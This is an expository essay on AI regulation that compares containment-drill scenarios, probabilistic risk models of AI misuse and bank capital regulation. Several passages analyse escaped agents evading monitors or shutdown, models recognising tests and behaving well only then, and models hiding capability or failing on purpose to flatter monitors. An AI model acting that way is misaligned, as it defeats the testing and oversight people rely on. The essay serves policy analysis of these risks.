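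If a scenario is meant to prove that a model is safe, all three objections succeed. Stopping one escaped agent in 14 minutes proves nothing about a model that helps someone make a weapon, or about an agent that waits until its monitors trust it. Touzet and colleagues have this kind of proof in mind when they argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero. They want research into AI designs that engineers could prove safe.

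Regulators can also use a scenario as a minimum requirement. Touzet and colleagues describe one from aviation, where a manufacturer must show that an aircraft can still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. Passing doesn't prove the aircraft is safe, and the requirement is useful even though aircraft also crash for other reasons. Each of the three objections affects a minimum requirement for AI differently.

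The weakest objection to reference scenarios is that the list will be incomplete. A developer that can stop a runaway agent is better prepared than one that cannot, whatever else might go wrong. A shutdown switch would also help after many other failures, much as a portable generator does at a reactor. The list may not need to be long, since Apollo Research reviewed 130 works on loss of control and extracted 12 concrete scenarios. An incomplete list could still draw attention away from other risks. The Kemeny commission found that concentrating on large pipe breaks had led the nuclear industry to neglect slower accidents, and AI developers could similarly focus on escaped agents and neglect other failures.

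The objection that models find ways around rules is more serious. Unlike a cooling pipe, an agent might look for a gap in the emergency procedures. The illustration partly addresses this by starting after the agent has got past the main barrier, but it does not cover an agent that also evades the second monitor or keeps a copy running where the switch cannot reach. The regulator can make such evasion harder by requiring the agents in the drill to attempt it. A pass would still apply only to agents of about the same ability, because a more capable model might succeed where they failed.

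Some failures cannot be tested, so even a minimum requirement cannot work for them. Apollo Research sorts loss of control by severity, from minor deviations, through "bounded" events that people can still contain at great cost, to "strict" ones that end in human extinction. A regulator can set a time limit for a small bounded event, such as an agent that is out of control for half an hour. But no measurable limit could show that a developer would recover from a strict event, because by definition nobody would survive it.

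Researchers have partly answered this objection by testing for the conditions that might lead to such an event. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, gave 13 models a score made of three parts, each based on separate tests:

score = misaligned motive × capability to do harm × evasion of monitoring

They multiplied the parts because they expected a serious risk only where all three were present. They then tested the models in 400 simulated cases and counted a failure whenever an agent completed a harmful task and a second AI model didn't detect it from the record. The scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' average failure rates, and 0.57 in a finer comparison across individual models and scenarios. Squaring these figures shows that the score accounts for about 71% of the variation in the first comparison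 but only 32% in the second.

The comparison is useful because capability alone did not explain the failures. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often. A regulator could therefore demand stricter containment for a model with a high test score. But the researchers compared test scores with simulations they designed themselves, and nobody can check either against a real, lasting loss of control.

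### Failures that have not happened yet

Regulators who write scenarios from past incidents tend to prepare for the worst that has already happened. For example, the 3.1-metre tsunami height in Fukushima's original licence came from a wave that reached a nearby port in 1960. Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare events, uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the belief that nothing worse than the past can happen. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary essay on whether drug-style licensing would suit AI, Carpenter (2024) thinks AI regulators are especially exposed to this problem.

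Carpenter explains the difficulty with a simple model from insurance. The total loss *X* over a period *t* is the sum of the losses from each harmful event:

*X*(*t*) = *Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + … + *Y*ₙ

Here *n* is the number of events in the period and each *Y* is the cost of one event. An insurer can estimate *X* if it knows how often events happen and how their costs vary. With AI, the largest possible *Y* may keep growing, and events just short of the worst may become more common. Even carefully kept records of past losses would then understate future ones.

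Calculating probabilities also requires a list of events. To find the chance that at least one of several separate harms will happen, an analyst adds up their probabilities, and can include only the harms that someone has thought of. Drug regulators have a good list. They know to look for liver damage, for instance, and how to measure it, but medicine took a century or more to reach that point. AI has no such list, and Carpenter doubts that anyone can yet attach probabilities to many of its possible harms.

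He therefore argues that imagining scenarios may be at least as important as assigning probabilities to them. He calls this "speculative pathology", the study of injuries nobody has suffered yet, and suggests doing it through war games, mathematical games and fiction written with expert advice. His example questions include when a misaligned system might take over a power grid and how the costs would be distributed.

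This is a good argument for describing more failures, which helps people who build risk models as much as people who write fixed scenarios. But a fixed scenario can be used sooner, because a regulator can require a developer to cope with a failure as soon as someone has described it, without waiting for an estimate of its frequency.

Carpenter warns against adopting the strictest possible rule just because somebody has imagined the end of the world. If a regulator assigned an infinite loss to one imagined event, no benefit could outweigh it. He recommends that every exercise in conjecture also consider how people would probably respond.

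One way to apply this to the illustration is to start from the worst incident on record and make each assumption more severe. The drill uses 1,000 agents because about 700 took part in a real attack. The developer would have to pass at 1,000, then simulate the drill with 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 and report the number of agents at which its defences stopped working. That would reveal a cliff edge like the one Fukushima's operators discovered too late, and the regulator would not have to guess how large the next incident will be. The exercise would still miss kinds of failure that nobody had imagined.

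### How quickly AI scenarios go out of date

In 2026, models solved AISI's tests about as fast as the institute could build them. About eight months after a model first completed "The Last Ones", two others solved Zero Energy, a harder range. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Zero Energy had taken five months to design, build and secure, and that models solved it the first time AISI used it. According to Engadget, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

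Shorter tests also became too easy. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were succeeding almost every time at the longest tasks in a narrower set of hacking problems, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). AISI had been using these problems to measure the length of task, in human working time, that models could complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and both models then exceeded that trend.

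Those estimates suggest how often a regulator would need to revise a scenario. If the length of task doubles every *d* months, it grows over *t* months by a factor of

2^(*t* / *d*)

If the length of the tasks that agents can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it will grow by a factor of nearly six between annual revisions of the scenario, or about 2.4 between six-monthly revisions. Longer tasks do not translate directly into greater danger, but a regulator who took as long to revise the scenario as the NRC has taken over its cladding limits would be preparing for agents no longer in use.

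The regulator therefore needs more than a fixed review date. It could require a review at least every six months, and an immediate one whenever a model finishes the reference range in half the time assumed or a real incident exceeds one of the scenario's assumptions. The acceptance criteria could stay the same through most of these reviews, so developers would not have to rebuild their procedures each time.

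Revising a scenario also lets regulators correct their own mistakes. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans a new version of Zero Energy with stronger isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. The error in the first version did little harm because AISI was only measuring models. If a developer's licence had depended on the result, the developer would have had good grounds to challenge it, so a regulator should try out a new scenario before enforcing it.

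A test that every new model passes can no longer rank models, but a regulator can still use it to justify an assumption in a containment drill. Once the best models solve Zero Energy every time, the regulator can assume that an escaped agent would take over a similar undefended network, and developers would have little room to object. The drill would still distinguish a company that stops the agent in 12 minutes from one that takes two hours.

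Models that recognise a test are a different problem, because they may behave well only while being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1, while people scored 0.92. Later in 2025, Anthropic reported that in about 13% of its automated trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected it was being tested. The true share could be higher, because a model may suspect a test without saying so. In May 2026, Apollo Research argued that evaluators need access to models' inner workings, because models' awareness of tests can undermine assessments.

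The effect on an estimate can be large. Suppose that an agent tries to escape in a fraction *e* of real tasks, recognises a fraction *q* of tests and always behaves well when it does. The tester will observe an escape rate of

*e* × (1 − *q*)

If the true rate is 1 in 100 and the agent recognises 90% of tests, the tester will see 1 escape in 1,000 tests. If it recognises every test, the tester will see none, however many tests they run.

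A containment drill avoids much of this error because the examiner orders the agent to escape, and so does not need to know how often it would choose to. Recognising the drill gives the agent no reason to stay inside, since its task is to leave. It could still escape clumsily on purpose to make the monitors look better than they are. Examiners could guard against this by having human hackers play the agent in some drills, although people work far more slowly than 1,000 copies of a model.

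The capability tests behind the scenario have the same weakness, because a model that hides its skill would lead the regulator to set the time limits too generously. Touzet and colleagues expect hard requirements to become necessary around the time developers can no longer evaluate their models properly, because the models either pass every test or routinely underperform. A regulator who waits for clear evidence of danger before writing a scenario might therefore find that the tests can no longer provide it.

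## Probabilistic risk models of AI harm

A containment drill assumes that the agent has already escaped, whereas a risk model has to estimate how often escapes happen and the probability of each later step needed for harm to occur.

Nuclear analysts estimate risk from the failure records of parts such as pumps and valves. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that analysts cannot easily break a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates. Their method therefore divides up the path to harm.

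### How to build a model

Suppose that a criminal group might use an AI model to break into a power company and cause a blackout. An analyst splits this path into steps, estimates the probability of each, combines them and compares the result with a risk threshold. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified version with three steps:

*P*(harm) = *P*(capability exists) × *P*(misuse | capability exists) × *P*(harm | misuse)

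The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability assumes the earlier steps have already happened, as in a reactor's event tree. The values below are invented and cover one year.

| Step | Probability | Possible evidence | Why it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can carry out the attack | 0.3 | Capability evaluations | Testers may not draw out everything the model can do |
| A group uses it for this purpose | 0.02 | Incident reports, police intelligence | Records seldom show whether attackers used AI |
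| The attack causes a blackout | 0.1 | Past attacks, expert opinion | Attackers and defenders change their methods |

Multiplying the three gives 0.0006, or about 1 in 1,700 per year. If the regulator's threshold is 0.001, or 1 in 1,000, the developer may release the model.

Evidence rarely gives analysts the exact probability they need. Wisakanto and colleagues imagine a red team, a group that attacks a system to test it, getting past a safety filter in 30% of its attempts. They would treat this as only partial evidence about real misuse, because conditions outside the test may differ. The risk also depends on the number of attempts, since an attacker with an independent 30% chance on each of five tries has an 83% chance of getting through at least once.

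When data are lacking, analysts use expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probabilities from specialists. In the version that Wisakanto and colleagues use, assessors estimate the risk separately, compare their reasons where they disagree widely, and estimate again. The team then keeps the highest estimate that still seems reasonable, to avoid understating the risk. One drawback is that the result depends on the team's size, since the highest of ten estimates will usually exceed the highest of three.

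Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to choose from nine broad bands of likelihood and six levels of severity, because nobody knows enough to justify exact figures. A spreadsheet converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9, and the main result is the highest level any scenario reaches. This keeps a severe risk from being averaged away, but it doesn't add risks together. Ten separate paths to a blackout, each with a probability of 0.0006, would give a total of about 0.006, six times the threshold, even though each path alone falls below it. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' safety frameworks often don't specify how to combine risks into an overall judgement.

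### What a threefold error does

An analyst would be doing well to know each of the three probabilities to within a factor of three, but errors of that size have a large effect on their product.

| | Each estimate three times too high | Central estimate | Each estimate three times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability exists | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Misuse | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Harm follows | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
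| Result | 0.00002 | 0.0006 | 0.016 |

The risk could be anywhere from 27 times lower to 27 times higher than the central estimate. The threshold of 0.001 falls well inside this range, so the calculation is not enough to decide whether to release the model.

Those extremes require all three estimates to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose instead that the errors are independent, that each is equally likely to be up or down by a given factor, and that each threefold range has a 90% chance of containing the right value. The 90% range for the result then narrows to about 0.00009 to 0.004. This range still includes the threshold, and the risk has about a one in three chance of exceeding it.

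The regulator also has to specify which figure it will compare with the threshold. In this example, the middle of the range is 0.0006, but the average of the possible results is about 0.0011, because tripling the risk adds more than dividing it by three takes away. A developer could pass with the middle value and fail with the average, using the same model and evidence.

### When the steps depend on each other

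An AI model's general ability can make several steps of an attack succeed together, much as a common-cause failure can make several of a reactor's safeguards fail together.

Suppose an attack has five steps, and an AI model has a 50% chance of managing each one. If the steps are statistically independent, the whole attack works about 3% of the time. If a single underlying skill determines all five, the model manages either all of them or none, and the attack works 50% of the time. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would understate the risk by a factor of 16.

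*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and risk. The paper concludes that most current AI risk models assume their factors are independent, and that modellers can rarely justify this assumption. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

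Dependence between steps can also lower the risk. If a new model is known to be good at attacking power companies, those companies may strengthen their defences before anyone misuses it. The conditional probabilities in the formula can reflect both effects, provided the analyst estimates each step given the earlier ones rather than taking the figures from separate studies.

The analyst's errors can also be correlated. An analyst who overrates AI may overestimate all three probabilities, which would widen the range of 0.00009 to 0.004 back towards the extremes in the table.

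Modelling these connections takes a lot of information. Five quantities have 10 possible pairs, and ten have 45. One tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each event to the events it affects. Jackson and colleagues describe a proposal to use such networks to decide when AI-assisted cyber attacks exceed a risk threshold. But an event with ten yes-or-no causes may need 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to represent a contest in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

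### Nine models of AI-assisted cyber attacks

SaferAI, a research organisation that studies AI risk management, has built nine models of cyber attacks in which criminals or governments use AI. Barrett, Murray and colleagues describe them in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Ziosi and colleagues give a simplified example of such a model, in which a moderately well-funded group uses AI to collect a small company's email addresses, write convincing messages and create ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay.

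The SaferAI models break each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers have used. They then estimate how AI changes four quantities, which combine roughly as follows:

yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The modellers first estimate these quantities without AI, using historical data where they can, and then estimate how much AI changes each one. Because the four quantities multiply, a 50% increase in each would make yearly damage about five times as high (1.5⁴ = 5.06). Separating the quantities also helps with choosing safeguards. If AI mainly lets each group attack more often, a developer could limit how much any one customer uses the model. If it mainly brings in new attackers, checking customers' identities might work better.

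The hardest part is converting a test score into one of these quantities. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tested a method for this in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They used Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions that had each taken the fastest human team between two minutes and almost 25 hours. Experts estimated how likely an attacker would be to succeed with an AI model's help, based on information about the puzzles that model could solve.

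Suppose the experts say that an attacker completes some step 20% of the time without AI, 30% of the time with a model that solves the easier puzzles, and 45% of the time with one that solves the hardest. A developer can then test a new model and look up the corresponding probability, without assembling the experts again. (These percentages are invented.)

SaferAI's models keep a range for each estimate. The modellers fit a curve to the experts' answers to show which probabilities the experts consider more or less likely. In a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then picks one value from each curve, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times to produce a range of results. This range will be too narrow if the computer picks the values independently when the quantities rise and fall together.

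Barrett and colleagues found that AI made attacks more effective, faster and able to reach more targets, and that the main reason varied by type of attack. These findings rest on expert judgement, not on a count of attacks. Because few people know both cybersecurity and AI well, SaferAI also used language models to simulate some of the experts. Participants in the 2026 workshop saw promise in this, but Jackson and colleagues warn that it is circular to estimate the risk from AI models by asking similar models, which might one day have reasons to answer strategically.

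Puzzle results are also an unreliable guide to real attacks, partly because the puzzles leave out defenders. Once an AI model can solve all 40 puzzles, the method gives the same probability for that model and every better one, just when the developer most needs to tell them apart. Harder benchmarks would help for a while, but the experts would have to redo their estimates for each one.

The baseline without AI will also become harder to estimate as criminals come to use AI routinely, because fewer attacks will show what they can do without it. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may eventually have to measure the difference AI makes by recruiting people to attempt tasks with and without an AI model.

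### A bioterrorism estimate and a laboratory trial

Researchers have already run a large experiment of this kind in biology. One of the better-known risk estimates in that field depends on how much AI helps people without laboratory experience.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how many deaths a given result in a capability evaluation would imply. The estimate assumes that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of people with a science degree who could make a virus as complex as influenza. Under that assumption, the yearly probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. This adds about 12,000 expected deaths per year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A small survey of experts and forecasters broadly supported the estimate, but with a lot of uncertainty.

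The 10-point increase is an assumption, but Hong and colleagues (2026) measured something close to it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus.

In the AI group, 5.2% of participants (about 4 of 77) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about 5 of 76) in the internet group. Because so few people succeeded, a 95% interval calculated from those counts is wide, ranging from AI lowering the success rate by about 10 percentage points to AI raising it by about 7.

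The individual tasks gave more information because more people completed them. For growing cells, the success rate was 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced their chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

This randomised trial measured one part of one path to harm, yet the top of its range is 3.5 times the bottom. No comparable experiment has measured the other steps in a bioterrorism model, such as how many people would want to carry out an attack. Assuming a threefold error either way in each step of the blackout example is therefore not especially pessimistic.

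Righetti's estimate describes what would follow if AI gave a certain amount of help, so the trial does not refute it. The trial does suggest that models available in mid-2025 did not give novices that much help, since an increase of 10 points lies outside the interval. Later models might, and people with science degrees might benefit more than novices. A regulator using the estimate would have to repeat the measurement as models improved.

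### The case for a threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sets out the argument for limiting estimated risk directly. A risk threshold applies to the outcomes the public cares about, deaths and economic damage. A capability threshold requires more safeguards once a model can perform certain tasks, and the ability to perform them is a proxy for those outcomes. A company might unknowingly set its capability threshold for hacking at a level that allows ten times as much expected harm as its threshold for persuasion. If it used the same risk threshold for both, it would have a reason to move safety spending to the more dangerous capability.

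A threshold set in advance also obliges the company to act on its risk estimate, and makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The threshold leaves the choice of safeguards open, which is useful while better ones are still being developed. By contrast, a fixed scenario that required a particular kind of monitor could keep an outdated product in use.

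Koessler and colleagues also give arguments against thresholds. The strongest is that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. They add that companies would have an incentive to produce low estimates, that a general-purpose technology has too many effects for its developer to be responsible for all of them, and that somebody has to decide how much harm is acceptable.

Other industries have reached very different answers to that last question. Under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, a yearly probability above 1 in 10,000 of an accident that kills 1,000 people is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is acceptable. The corresponding Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels are 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion, which makes them 100,000 times as strict. Regulators who copied an existing number for AI would still have to explain why they chose it.

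How strict a risk threshold is also depends on what it covers. American regulators used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers from a rocket launch: falling debris, toxic gas and the pressure wave from an explosion. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total almost unchanged. If an AI regulator set a threshold of 0.001 but let developers split a risk into ten narrower ones, it would in effect allow ten times as much risk.

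For harms that already happen without AI, such as cyber attacks, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the increase in risk that AI causes. A limit on total risk could be exceeded before AI adds anything. In Righetti's figures, the estimated risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is 0.15% per year without help from AI, which is already 15 times the British limit for an accident with 1,000 deaths, and an AI developer can do little about that existing risk. But it is unclear what the increase should be measured against. If each company compares its model with those its competitors have released, every company could add a little risk without crossing the threshold.

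As with the ammonia store, a regulator can use a threshold to make some decisions even when the risk estimate has large errors. Righetti estimates that AI adds 0.85 percentage points to the yearly risk, which is 85 times the British limit. If that figure were 27 times too high, the added risk would still be about three times the limit. A regulator who accepted the limit and the structure of the estimate could conclude, without a precise number, that an AI model that gave that much help needed strong safeguards. The remaining question would be whether the model gave that much help, which a trial can address.

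### Using a threshold indirectly

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, because tests of capability are more reliable than estimates of risk. The blackout example can be run backwards to show how. If the probability of misuse is 0.02 and the probability that harm follows is 0.1, the risk stays below 0.001 as long as

*P*(capability exists) ≤ 0.001 / (0.02 × 0.1) = 0.5

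The developer could therefore require stronger safeguards once tests indicated that the model was more likely than not able to carry out the attack. Staff would then only have to check test results before each release, without estimating criminals' intentions again.

The capability threshold looks firmer than it is because it is calculated from the most doubtful numbers, the estimates for misuse and harm. If both estimates are three times too low, the threshold should be about 0.06 instead of 0.5. If both are three times too high, even a model that could certainly carry out the attack would stay below the corrected threshold.

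This may be why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, at least until estimates improve. For example, a company whose estimate exceeded the threshold might have to notify its board or regulator, or run further tests. Such a rule tolerates errors better than an automatic ban, but it gives up some of the benefit of committing in advance, because a company that only has to weigh the estimate against other considerations can usually find one that outweighs it.

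Developers already rely on capability thresholds. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some treat them as points where they must stop, while others treat them as a series of steps that call for stronger safeguards. Many don't include a safety margin. The calculation above suggests that a developer that wanted a margin for threefold errors in both of the other estimates would have to act at a probability of 0.06, not 0.5.

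### The case against relying on the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity should have no role in policy.

They consider three ways to estimate a probability. An insurer counts similar past events, but no earlier cases resemble the arrival of superhuman AI. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from a well-tested theory, but no such theory exists for AI. The only remaining method is personal judgement, and they think that presenting it as a number gives it unwarranted authority.

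Good forecasters have track records that others can check, but only on fairly common events. A few hundred ordinary forecasts are too few to show whether a person can tell a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while forecasters with excellent records gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

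This objection is stronger for models of more severe harms, which are also the harms for which regulators most want a numerical risk estimate. Ransomware attacks happen every day, and insurers have records of what they cost, so people modeling AI-assisted ransomware have some past cases to draw on. There are very few past cases of bioterrorism and none of permanent loss of control over AI.

Many of the people who build AI risk models share part of this concern. Murray and Wisakanto co-wrote the 2026 workshop paper, which discusses their own methods. Jackson and colleagues say that modellers normally test a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened, as insurers do with floods. For catastrophic AI harms there are no outcomes to compare with the predictions, and the models are meant to prevent the events that would test them.

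Workshop participants also thought that many current models give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover a few scenarios out of a very large number. If the modelled scenarios already add up to more than the threshold, and their estimates are sound, the regulator has grounds to refuse, since the missing scenarios can only add to the total. But if they add up to less, the regulator still doesn't know whether the total risk is acceptable.

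A risk model with 50 steps can represent an attack more faithfully than one with three, but someone has to estimate 50 probabilities. The workshop's participants doubted that current data could support such models, and warned that the added detail might make guesses look like measurements.

### Are ranges, rankings and assumptions enough?

Defenders of risk models can accept most of these criticisms and still find the models useful. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that their results will be imprecise and that another team might not reproduce them, but they argue that a rough estimate with its reasoning written down is a better basis for a decision than just calling something "plausible".

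A range is most useful when all of it lies on one side of the threshold, as with the bioterrorism figures. The blackout estimate is harder to use because the threshold of 0.001 is only 1.7 times the central estimate of 0.0006. The developer would have to know the risk to within a factor of 1.7 to be sure of passing. Even if it knew two of the three probabilities exactly, a threefold error in the third would give a range of 0.0002 to 0.0018, which still includes the threshold. More research on any single step, even a very good trial, might therefore not settle the decision.

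The regulator can avoid this deadlock by deciding in advance who bears the burden of uncertainty. It might require the top of the range to be below the threshold. In the example the top is 0.016, so the developer would need safeguards that cut the risk by a factor of about 16, better evidence, or both. Jackson and colleagues also suggest that a model used to enforce a threshold may need cautious assumptions and an upper-bound estimate. This rule gives the developer a reason to reduce uncertainty, but a small company that couldn't pay for trials might have to install safeguards it didn't need.

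As with reactor accidents that start from the same event, an error in the total risk doesn't change the ranking of safeguards on the same path. Suppose that checking customers' identities would cut misuse by 80%, and that warning power companies early would halve the chance of a blackout. The identity checks would leave a risk of 0.00012 and the warnings 0.0003. At the top of the range, the figures are 0.003 and 0.008, so the identity checks leave less risk in both cases. But the developer still needs to know that the checks would cut misuse by 80%. If criminals could switch to another company's model, the true figure might be 20%, and the warnings would be the better choice.

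Rankings of different dangers are less reliable. Suppose a second path to harm has a central estimate of 0.002, more than three times the estimate for the blackout. If both estimates have independent errors of the size assumed earlier, there is still a 23% chance that the blackout is the greater risk. A ranking this uncertain may be good enough for deciding which danger to study first, but it is a weak reason to leave the other without safeguards.

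Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do, and giving more weight to conclusions that the models share. Two models might give different estimates of yearly damage but rank three safeguards in the same order. Such agreement is good evidence only if the models are different enough. If they use the same benchmark, catalogue of attacks and small group of experts, they may agree because they share the same mistakes. At the ammonia store, teams agreed partly because they had left out the same possible causes.

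The written assumptions in a risk model are the part most likely to be useful even when its total is unreliable, because new evidence can contradict them one at a time. Suppose an analyst had written in early 2025 that AI made a novice five times as likely to complete a typical laboratory task. The trial's range of 0.74 to 2.62 would have been a clear reason to lower that figure for the models of the time, but it would have been consistent with an assumption that AI doubled the chance. An analyst who had written only that the risk was "moderate" would have had nothing specific to correct.

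A risk model works only if someone keeps checking its assumptions. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the evidence and level of confidence behind each assumption, then reviewing the model when something relevant changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI model or the discovery of a new kind of attack. People outside the company also need to see the assumptions. Workshop participants favoured publishing general findings and giving the details only to trusted technical bodies, because a precise account of how an attack could succeed might help someone carry it out. The public might then learn that a developer's blackout model had three steps, but not that the developer had put the chance of misuse at 0.02.

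## When the regulated company builds the model or knows the test

Bank supervisors have long seen how companies respond when a risk estimate or a test determines their obligations. A large bank may use an internal model, its own statistical estimate of its risks, to calculate how much capital it needs. Many of the same banks must also pass a supervisory stress test, in which the regulator chooses a hypothetical recession and calculates how much each bank would lose.

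Capital is the money that a bank's shareholders lose before its depositors and other lenders lose anything. A bank with more capital can survive larger losses, but its shareholders usually earn a lower return. Banks therefore have a reason to want a low capital requirement from either method.

### How a bank's own estimate sets its requirement

The international Basel standards require a bank to have capital equal to at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. Under the standardised approach, regulators set the weights. A loan to a company without a credit rating usually counts at 100%, so the bank needs €80,000 of capital for a €1 million loan.

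If its supervisor approves, a bank can instead estimate the probability that each borrower will default within a year. It puts this estimate into a formula written by the regulators:

capital = share lost on default × (default rate in a very bad year − average default rate) × adjustment for the loan's length

The very bad year is one so severe that only one year in 1,000 would be worse, and the formula derives its default rate from the bank's average. If the bank estimates an average of 1%, the bad-year rate comes out at about 14%. With the usual assumptions for a company loan, a 45% loss on default and two and a half years left to run, the results are:

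| Bank's estimate of yearly default probability | Risk weight | Capital for a €1 million loan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 49% | €39,600 |
| 0.5% | 70% | €55,700 |
| 1% | 92% | €73,900 |
| 1.5% | 106% | €84,500 |
| 2% | 115% | €91,900 |

A bank that reports 1% when the true figure is 1.5% holds about 13% less capital than the formula intends. If the true figure is 2%, it holds about 20% less.

### What banks did with their models

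Behn, Haselmann and Vig, in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied individual loans in Germany, where banks adopted internal models one portfolio at a time as supervisors approved each model. For several years, the same bank had some loans under its own estimates and others still under the standard weights. The economists could therefore compare the two groups within a bank during the same financial crisis.

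The default rates the banks estimated were 0.5 to 1 percentage point lower than the actual rates. Loans made under the internal models defaulted more often than loans still under standard weights, even though the models gave them lower risk weights. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans made under the internal models, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than they reported to the regulator.

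Banks did not choose at random which portfolios to move first, so the type of loan may explain some of the difference. But loan type would not explain why the estimates were too low for the loans they covered. Supervisors had examined and approved each model before the bank could use it, so their approval did not prevent the error.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, studied trading, where a regulator can discover a bad estimate much sooner. Each day a bank reports its value-at-risk, an amount that its trading losses should exceed on only one day in 100. If a bank's estimates are accurate, its losses should exceed them two or three times in a year of 250 trading days. Using records from the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013, they found that banks' losses exceeded the reported figures much more often in the quarter after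 their equity capital fell. In a first draft, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2014) estimated that a one-standard-deviation fall in equity led to three times as many of these excess losses.

An innocent explanation is that market turmoil both reduces a bank's capital and makes its losses harder to predict. Begley and colleagues addressed this by using the Basel rules, under which regulators multiply a bank's trading requirement by three if it had up to four violations in the past year, and by more as the count rises, reaching four at ten violations. The benefit of underreporting therefore changes abruptly at certain counts, and the banks' behaviour changed with it. Underreporting was also most frequent when the whole financial system was under strain, which is when a supervisor most needs accurate figures.

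A bank can get a lower risk figure without falsifying anything. For example, it has to decide how many years of past prices to use, and a calm period will make its trading look safer. Each choice may be defensible, so a regulator who examines them one at a time may find nothing wrong.

### The output floor

The Basel Committee, which writes the international standards, responded in December 2017 with a limit on how much a bank can save by using its own models. Once the rule is fully phased in, the bank must use whichever of these two figures is larger:

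risk-weighted assets = max(bank's own figure, 72.5% × standardised figure)

Suppose the standard weights give a total of €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion. The bank must use €72.5 billion, which raises its minimum capital from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion. The European Union began with a floor of 50% in 2025 and is raising it in steps to 72.5% in 2030.

The floor limits the damage from a bad model but doesn't improve the model. A bank whose own figure is €85 billion can still gain by lowering it to €72.5 billion. A bank already at the floor gains nothing by understating its risk further, but its capital requirement also doesn't rise if it replaces a strong corporate borrower with a weak one that has the same standard weight, so the floor's value depends on how well those weights measure risk.

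### How a supervisory stress test works

In a stress test, the regulator does most of the work. The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve ran the first large one in 2009, when investors no longer believed what banks said about their losses. Michael Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, recalls that the test covered 19 institutions and found that ten of them needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital. Nine of the ten raised their share privately within six months. Barr, who worked at the Treasury at the time and is now a Federal Reserve governor, attributes much of the test's success to the government's promise to supply capital if investors would not.

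The annual test that followed has four steps:

1. The Fed writes a scenario, such as a severe recession in which unemployment reaches 10%.
2. Its models use data from each bank to estimate losses and income in that scenario.
3. The Fed finds the lowest point that the bank's capital ratio would reach.
4. The projected fall, plus a year of planned dividends, becomes an extra buffer that the bank must hold. The minimum buffer is 2.5%.

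If a bank's ratio would drop from 12% to 9.5% and its dividends amount to 0.5%, its buffer is 3%. Nobody estimates how likely the recession is. In the June 2026 test's scenario, house prices fell by 30% and commercial property prices by 39%. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported that, in this scenario, the 32 banks lost $708 billion on their loans and all stayed above the minimum.

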